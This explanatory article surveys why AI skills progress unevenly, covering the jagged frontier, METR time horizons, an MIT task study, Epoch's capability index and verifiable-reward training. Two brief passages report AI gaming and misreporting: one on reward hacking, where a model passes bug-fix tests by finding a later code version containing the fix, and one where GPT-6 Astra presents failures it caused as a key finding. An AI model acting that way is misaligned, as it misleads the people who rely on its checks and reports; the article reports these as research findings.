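# Uneven progress across AI skills, and whether the slow ones will hold back automation

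## What does it mean for AI skills to progress unevenly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some skills than at others. They have become very good at programming and mathematics, for example, but remain unreliable at some skills that most office workers would call easier. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that a system is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

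Two results from late 2026 illustrate how far apart AI skills can be. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found every step valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

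A few weeks earlier Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had tried out leading models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and was given many examples of Epoch's house style. It produced a cluttered chart with too much information to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

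Skills are also uneven within a single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by Epoch, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But in Epoch's office trial, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The setup error is ordinary, but Astra's failure to recognise it would worry a supervisor.

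Even the Riemann proof shows uneven skill. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but the attempt ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Skills, tasks, jobs and remote work

Much confusion about automation comes from using "skill", "task", "job" and "occupation" interchangeably. A skill is an ability that a worker or a machine uses across many pieces of work, such as writing code or choosing what a chart should leave out. A task is one piece of work with a result that someone can accept or reject, such as making a chart or checking an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that an employer gives one person, along with deciding what to do next and dealing with colleagues. An occupation is a family of similar jobs, such as accountant or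 graphic designer.

AI can take over one task in a job without taking over the whole job. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But a person still has to make the graphic that Fable cluttered, which is part of the same line of work.

Remote work is work that someone can do entirely through a computer. A nurse who spends two hours a day on patient records does computer work but does not have a remote job. A freelance animator or data analyst usually does. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on paid projects of that sort. Someone who predicts that AI will soon do most remote work is predicting nothing about nursing and little about the many office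 jobs that include site visits or in-person meetings.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Researchers knew well before today's AI that different tasks are hard for people and for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Other AI researchers, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made the same point in the 1980s.

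The usual explanation is that walking and recognising faces feel effortless because evolution shaped them over millions of years, and people have no conscious access to how they do them. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." People therefore misjudge which abilities are simple, and engineers who rely on that judgment will expect the wrong things to be easy. Robotics still has this problem, and the sim-to-real gap makes it worse, because skills learned in simulation work less well in the real world.

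Moravec's paradox only partly explains the late-2026 contrast, because proving a theorem and laying out a chart are both desk work that doesn't require a body. For unevenness within office work, most people now use the term "jagged frontier", from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They pictured the limit of what AI can do as an irregular line running through knowledge work, so two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

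The experiment involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and others worked without AI. In one set of tasks, which lay inside the frontier, consultants had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. In another task, which the researchers had chosen because it lay outside the frontier, consultants had to give business advice based on a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked sufficient by itself, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews.

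AI improved a worker's performance by as much as 40% on tasks inside the frontier, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works. On the task outside the frontier, people using AI performed an average of 19 percentage points worse than people without it. Some of the AI's wrong answers looked credible, and skilled consultants accepted them.

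These numbers are dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a current model might well read the interview notes properly. The experiment also compared people with AI to people without it, so it did not measure what GPT-4 could do alone. And because the researchers picked a single task that they expected to go badly, the result shows that such tasks existed in 2023 but not how common they were. The durable finding is that professionals had trouble telling which tasks the AI could handle.

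### "Jagged AGI" in November 2026

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor and one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, has since applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with the general abilities of a person. In April 2025, he said that the best models of the time could count as "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that users often needed expertise to find out where the models worked well (quoted in Willison, 2025).

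By November 2026 his description had changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. Even on this narrow definition, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI. He no longer attributes the shortfall to simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe.

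In Mollick's trials, Fable worked out from a single prompt how to control a small light-up keyboard for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this work from a team of MBA students. He ended the trial before learning whether Fable could run the business, and he doubted it could do so alone.

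A third trial went less smoothly. Mollick wanted a website that recreated the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course in a form people would enjoy. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game where visitors rang bells. Its explanations of a poem's rhythm were confident but ignored what Auden himself had said about the work. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He admits that he cannot always tell whether the AI had poor taste or his request was poor.

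Tests that one experienced user chose himself are weak evidence, but Epoch's trial, which used written standards, points to the same conclusion. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones, such as designing an informative experiment and interpreting the results. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met Epoch's standard for its employees.

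### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about unevenness usually involve three separate claims:

- Levels differ. At a given moment, AI is better at some skills than at others.
- Rates differ. AI improves faster at some skills than at others.
- The slowest skill sets the pace. Automation as a whole can go no faster than the skill that improves least.

Everything described so far supports the claim about levels, but the claim about pace needs its own evidence, as an invented example shows.

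Suppose a firm does two kinds of work in equal amounts, translating manuals and checking invoices. This year an AI system handles 70% of the manuals and 40% of the invoices well enough that nobody has to correct them, and each year both figures rise by 10 points. The skill levels stay 30 points apart, but they rise at the same rate. Invoice checking doesn't hold back translation, because a manual can go out whether or not the system can check an invoice. The share of the firm's work that AI does rises from 55% this year to 65% next year and 75% the year after. If progress on invoices stopped, that share would still rise by 5 points a year while translation kept improving.

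If every order instead needs both a translated manual and a checked invoice, and no employee may step in where the system fails, AI can complete at most 40% of orders, however good its translations become. Invoice checking is then a bottleneck, or what economists call a weak link. The AI system is the same in both cases, but the firm's tasks depend on one another differently, which you couldn't discover by testing the AI alone.

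Levels and rates are also easy to confuse in real data. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to keep them apart. For each task *i* they compare the model's score *x* with the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of human scores:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

A *z* of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the human average. Extreme values are capped, for instance at plus or minus 3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these *z* values across all the tasks. *J* is zero when a model has the same *z* on every task, whether that is above or below the human average. People have uneven skills too, so *J* measures unevenness relative to the usual human pattern. The change in *J* from one model to the next shows whether the skill profile is becoming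 more or less uneven.

Their worked example has two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on the mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, which gives a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and *J* fell to 0.91 because the weaker skill had improved faster. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Part of the fall in *J* also comes from the test's ceiling, since the competition has 15 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already getting about 13 of them right, which left the mathematics score almost no room to rise.

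Choosing the list of tasks is also a problem. One official catalogue that Morris and colleagues cite has 232 work activities, and another has about 14,000 skills. A model's abilities might look fairly even on the short list and very uneven on the long one.

### The drop-in remote worker

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that an employer could take on much as it takes on a new remote employee. It would get accounts, instructions and some background, then do the whole job without the firm having to reorganize its work to suit the AI. The phrase spread after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the chatbots of the time were held back more by practical limits than by a lack of intelligence. They could not use a computer as an employee does, knew nothing about the firm, and could not work on a problem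 for long.

On that view unevenness is temporary, because developers are working through the gaps one by one. Computer use is one of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps can also close abruptly. Mantell and Stewart cite Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that the best models could once barely finish. Six months later, the best models won more than nine in ten runs at its easiest setting.

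Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, adds another reason to expect progress to come in jumps. A single failed step can block a whole workflow, so fixing it may unblock everything that depends on it. He borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds a system back. Mollick also notes that some limits are institutional, such as clinical trials and drug approval, and a better model does not remove them.

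Epoch's trial comes close to a direct test of AI as a drop-in worker. Each model received about as much context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each of 11 tasks with no human help. The researchers concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch," but they expect models to become able to do the tasks one by one, as they already have with basic charts. In an earlier article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work to AI. It failed every task, but he still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

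The basic charts support that expectation less than they seem to. They were the kind of well-defined task that models already did best, so progress on them is weak evidence of how soon experiment design will follow. The two leading models in October met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists, but Hong and colleagues warn that these may have been the easier items, so the remaining 35% could take much more than a third of the total effort.

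An employer can hand a whole job to a drop-in AI worker only when the system can do every essential task in it, so the slowest of the required skills determines when such a worker arrives. Automation in general has no such requirement, since a firm can give AI the tasks it does well and keep people on the others. Someone could therefore expect the drop-in worker to arrive late and still expect AI to do most remote work, measured in hours, well before then.

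## How far apart are the rates of progress in different skills?

Comparing rates of progress in different skills requires a common unit. An AI model that gains ten points on both a mathematics test and a computer-use test may not have improved equally at both, because points may be much harder to gain on one than on the other. The best-known unit is the time people take to do a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to measure a model's "time horizon". A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour.

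By that measure, AI is improving several times faster at some skills than at others. In 2025 METR found that AI's time horizon was doubling about every three months in competition mathematics and about every 20 months in self-driving. But most of the desk-based skills that METR could test were improving at similar rates, and a large MIT study of text-based work found broad, fairly even progress.

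### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that a computer can score. A three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

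The researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timing.

Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the logarithm of the human time:

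*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses *p* = 50% at the horizon, where *t* equals *h* and the difference between the logarithms is zero.

With base-2 logarithms, *β* averages roughly 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a follow-up that applied the method to other skills. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have about a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 77% chance of completing a half-hour one. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 24 minutes, about five times shorter than its two-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

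A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task, because its skills can vary even among software tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

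The horizon also depends on whose time the researchers measure. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI's results matched what the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon measured against contractors could therefore be 7 to 24 minutes measured against maintainers. But if that ratio stays the same each year, the doubling time doesn't change.

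### Horizons and doubling times in different domains

To compare domains, METR used published AI scores for most skills instead of running new experiments. It estimated how long people need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and fitted the same kind of curve to the AI scores. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed the curve had the usual steepness of 0.6. The results describe the best models of early to mid-2025.

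| Skill | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competition mathematics | Within the range of 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months on one test |
| Science questions and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40 to 100 times shorter than the skills above | Similar to the skills above |
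| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable; METR used time between failures | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

AI was weaker at computer use than at software tasks, but it was improving no more slowly. If its horizon was 100 minutes on software tasks and 50 times shorter on computer use, the computer-use horizon was about two minutes. Closing that gap would take between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. METR also put computer use about two years behind. Clumsy tools may have caused part of the lag, since the creators of one computer-use test traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

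Self-driving improved much more slowly. In the time it takes to double once, a skill that doubles every three months improves about 100-fold. But this is the loosest comparison in the table, because it compares one company's driving software with test scores from many AI developers, and METR had to use a different method for self-driving.

The unit works poorly for video. Models did only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones, so the curve of success rate against video length was too flat to give a useful 50% point. People can also skip through a video, so its running time is a poor guide to how long they take to answer a question about it.

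METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that even skills with horizons of seconds or minutes could reach days or weeks within five years. Computer use was the only skill in the comparison with such a short horizon, so the evidence that weak skills usually catch up is thin. The benchmarks also left out most of what managers and nurses do, although METR notes that these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

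### What a difference in rates does to a forecast

Skills that start level can end up far apart if they improve at different rates. Suppose a job needs two skills, and AI has a one-hour horizon in each. The job requires a 32-hour horizon in both, which is five doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 4 months in one skill and every 12 months in the other, the first will reach 32 hours in 20 months and the second in 60. After 20 months, the slower skill will be at only about three hours.

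Now suppose that both skills double every 4 months, but the weaker one starts at just under two minutes. It needs ten doublings, so it is ready in 40 months, 20 months after the stronger one. That delay is the same however demanding the job is. In the original example, raising the requirement from 32 hours to 64 lengthens the delay from 40 months to 48, because the extra doubling takes the slow skill a year and the fast one four months.

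Both forecasts assume rates stay constant. If the slow skill in the original example began doubling every 6 months after the first year, it would be ready in 36 months instead of 60. A forecaster who expects training on that skill to improve could accept today's doubling times and still reject the 60-month forecast.

### METR's newest figures

METR's own trend has sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

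METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

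Such long horizons are hard to measure. To locate the 50% point well, researchers need plenty of tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and strong models had begun to fail too few. The January version had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks to address this.

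With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis to test the effect of uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's estimates of the rate of progress deserve more trust than its estimates of the horizons themselves.

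Even when time horizons are measured well, a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds outside software, which Fithian did not test, a skill with a two-minute horizon could catch up quickly for a while and then slow down.

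### The MIT evidence for even progress

In METR's picture, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, and the fairly sharp boundary between them moves toward longer tasks over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a paper from the MIT FutureTech group, calls this a crashing wave, because workers whose tasks lie just beyond the boundary would see AI go from useless to competent in a short time. The researchers instead found a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually at short and long tasks together.

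They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks. For each, they had GPT-5 write self-contained examples of about 150 words. The results so far cover 6,648 of these tasks.

Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters weren't told that AI had written the answers. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates.

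Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates by occupational group ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the text-based part of the work. The rate was 55.6% in computer and mathematical occupations, lower than the 63.9% in office and administrative support. The computer and mathematical tasks took about 20 hours on average, compared with 3 for the office tasks.

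The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Progress was also even, with newer models improving by similar amounts on short and long tasks and across all but a few occupational groups. This is direct evidence against large differences in rates of progress, at least within text-based work.

Mertens and colleagues project that success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 at minimally sufficient quality, or 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's. The projection assumes that the odds of success keep multiplying by the same factor each year. On 90-minute tasks, the odds rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1 in 15 months, and continuing at that pace gives a success rate of roughly 92% at the start of 2030. They call their figures an upper bound because they expect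 growth in computing power to become harder to sustain. METR's November update showed no slowdown in progress on software tasks.

### Why MIT and METR disagree

The disagreement is mostly about the shape of progress. In the MIT data, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way, they found a slope four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

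They considered several explanations for why the METR curve is steeper than the MIT curves. METR's set includes tasks of a few seconds that AI almost never fails, but the slope stayed steep when they removed the shortest ones. Workers may have misjudged how long the tasks take, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the difference. Analysing each model separately didn't make the MIT curves much steeper. They think the difference most likely comes from the kind of task, because METR mainly uses software problems with definite right answers, where one mistake can ruin the result, while the MIT tasks are varied and open-ended.

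The format of the MIT tasks may matter just as much. A project that takes a person 20 hours usually involves finding files, asking colleagues and fixing mistakes. In the MIT version, the model received everything it needed in a paragraph and only had to write a short answer. That removes much of what makes long work hard, so one would expect the curve to flatten somewhat. The researchers acknowledge that their design leaves out work with software and repeated exchanges with other people. They also note that the word limit could have lowered scores on longer tasks, although 84% of answers were under 600 words.

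The MIT study also shows why doubling times can mislead. By METR's measure, the models it tested were improving very fast, with the feasible task length doubling every 2.7 months. But doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a gain of two points counts as a doubling. The researchers prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. Doubling times are comparable between skills only when success rates fall at a similar rate as tasks get longer.

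Both results can be right. AI may improve evenly at writing acceptable answers to well-explained problems but unevenly at the rest of a remote job, such as using software and dealing with people. The MIT data can't show how evenly AI improves at those other parts, because the researchers had to exclude them.

### One score for many benchmarks

Epoch AI compares models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it builds from 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of the tests, so Epoch uses the models that took several of them to work out how hard each test is relative to the others. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each model gets a single capability number. The expected score then follows a logistic curve much like METR's:

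expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year. The same ECI gain raises scores more on benchmarks with steeper curves, so steady progress on the index can accompany very uneven progress on individual tests.

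Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's capability from the tests in one field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have mostly scored higher on software, and lower on mathematics, than their general ECI suggests. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

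These gaps compare Claude with other language models, not with people. If every company's models improved twice as fast at mathematics as at software, the difference would appear mostly as steeper curves for the mathematics tests, and each model's two scores could still be equal. The separate scores help people choose between models, but they can't show whether AI as a whole is becoming more uneven.

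A single index works only because benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a model that does well at programming is likely to do well at science questions too. Statisticians call this shared variation a common factor, and it is large in AI benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues found a related pattern in METR's data, where models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

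A large common factor shows that skills move in the same direction, but not that they move at similar speeds, so the slow skills could still fall far behind. In the earlier example, one skill's horizon doubles every 4 months and the other's every 12. If you plotted the logarithm of one horizon against the logarithm of the other, the points would form a perfectly straight line, even as the gap between the horizons kept growing.

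### Profiles of strengths and weaknesses

A single number doesn't show which skills are weak, so some researchers publish a profile instead. Morris and colleagues propose a chart with one bar per task, showing the *z* values behind their jaggedness index. Two models with the same index can have very different profiles, and an employer would want to know which bars are low.

The bars depend heavily on which people the researchers compare the model with. In the example from Google's Gemini models, the mathematics bar compares the model with expert competitors, and the puzzle bar compares it with a more general group. If the mathematics bar used ordinary adults instead, it would probably be taller and the model would look more uneven. The cap on extreme values makes the model look less uneven. If a model were six standard deviations above people in mathematics and four above them in programming,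 a cap of three would make the two bars equal and hide any difference in their rates of improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) instead compares AI with people on broad cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and knowledge. This keeps the profile short and ties it to decades of research on human intelligence. Morris and colleagues warn that a list designed around people may leave out abilities that only machines have. They also note that high scores on cognitive tests may not carry over to practical work, so the link needs to be checked for AI. A list of job skills is easier for an employer to interpret, but it changes as jobs change.

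The published scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores cover models available by October 2025, and Morris and colleagues' example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. METR's comparison across domains and the MIT ratings also stop at models from 2025. All four sources are still useful for their methods and for the rates of progress in that period, but they don't show what a model can do in December 2026.

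### Skills that are hard to grade

Nearly all of these measurements are skewed towards work that is easy to score. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and check, which also makes them easy to train on, and METR expects real work in the same field to be harder. METR also says researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Both effects would make the published gaps between skills smaller than the real ones, because the weakest skills are the least likely to have a benchmark.

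Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance on both improved at a similar rate. That is reassuring, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

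In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is far larger in real work. He estimates that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But Naam derived the METR-style figures from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements, and four months is a short time to establish a trend. Part of the gap may also come from whose time the companies count, since METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as insiders.

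METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is an improvement, but verbal grades can't give a doubling time to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

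## Why do some skills improve faster than others?

Skills that are hard to grade are hard to measure and may also improve slowly, because AI developers train models by scoring their attempts at tasks. Code and mathematics suit this training unusually well. Researchers also blame unrealistic practice environments, a shortage of data, slow feedback and developers' priorities. These causes overlap, since a task that a computer can check is also easy to practise and produces plenty of data. They don't mean that skills without an automatic check must fall behind, although training on mathematics and code alone seems to do little for some other skills.

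### Automatic checking

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The training program picks a question and gives it to the model.
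2. The model produces several answers.
3. A checking program, called a verifier, gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that answers like the correct ones become more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and two of the fixes pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with that average, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. If all eight had failed, every score would equal the average, and the model would have no difference to learn from.

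Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already solve occasionally. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the companies that sell them training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). At 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, so the model may learn very little even if the check is perfect.

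Code and formal proof suit the method because their checks are fast and consistent. Tests can check a program in seconds, and Lean can check every step of a proof. For work with no such check, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that an automatic check is much cheaper to run than this second model. It is also harder to fool, as long as passing it means doing the task.

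In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy describes verifiable tasks as ones that AI can practise. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, he writes, people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, and many solutions can be checked at once. The scores should also closely match the quality of the solutions and rank them instead of only passing or failing them.

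Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But benchmarks favour work that is easy to score, a bias Epoch AI compares to searching under a streetlight, so these results can't show how quickly AI would have learned other tasks.

The strongest objection is that people can make a task easier to check. Wei himself notes that anyone can check solutions to a competition problem with an answer key, or to a programming problem with good tests. But these checks may cover only part of the task. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass a program's tests, but some are better designed than others. Models also find ways to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that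 already contains the fix. Automatic checking is therefore a better explanation for rapid progress in writing working code than for progress in designing software well.

### The sim-to-real gap

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, emphasizes practice. He starts with robots, which often learn in simulation because practice there is fast and cheap. The startup Figure used simulation to teach a robot to walk, collecting "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours." The real robot could then walk without any adjustment.

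Hammering a nail is harder to learn in simulation than walking. The simulation has to reproduce the forces and friction between the hand and the hammer, and if it is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says walking is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything." Lee argues that most valuable physical work is more like hammering, because it involves objects that react in complicated ways, such as a rope or a half-full glass of wine. Without a good simulation, a company must pay people to demonstrate the task or let an unreliable robot learn on the job, and both are slower and more expensive than simulation.

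Lee then applies the same argument to work on computers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, and the rules were the same when it played people. Programming languages also have exact rules, so code that works in training will usually work elsewhere. Lean makes mathematics similarly precise. But almost every office profession involves other people and the outside world, which Lee considers nearly impossible to simulate. He expects this to limit how quickly AI can replace workers in those professions.

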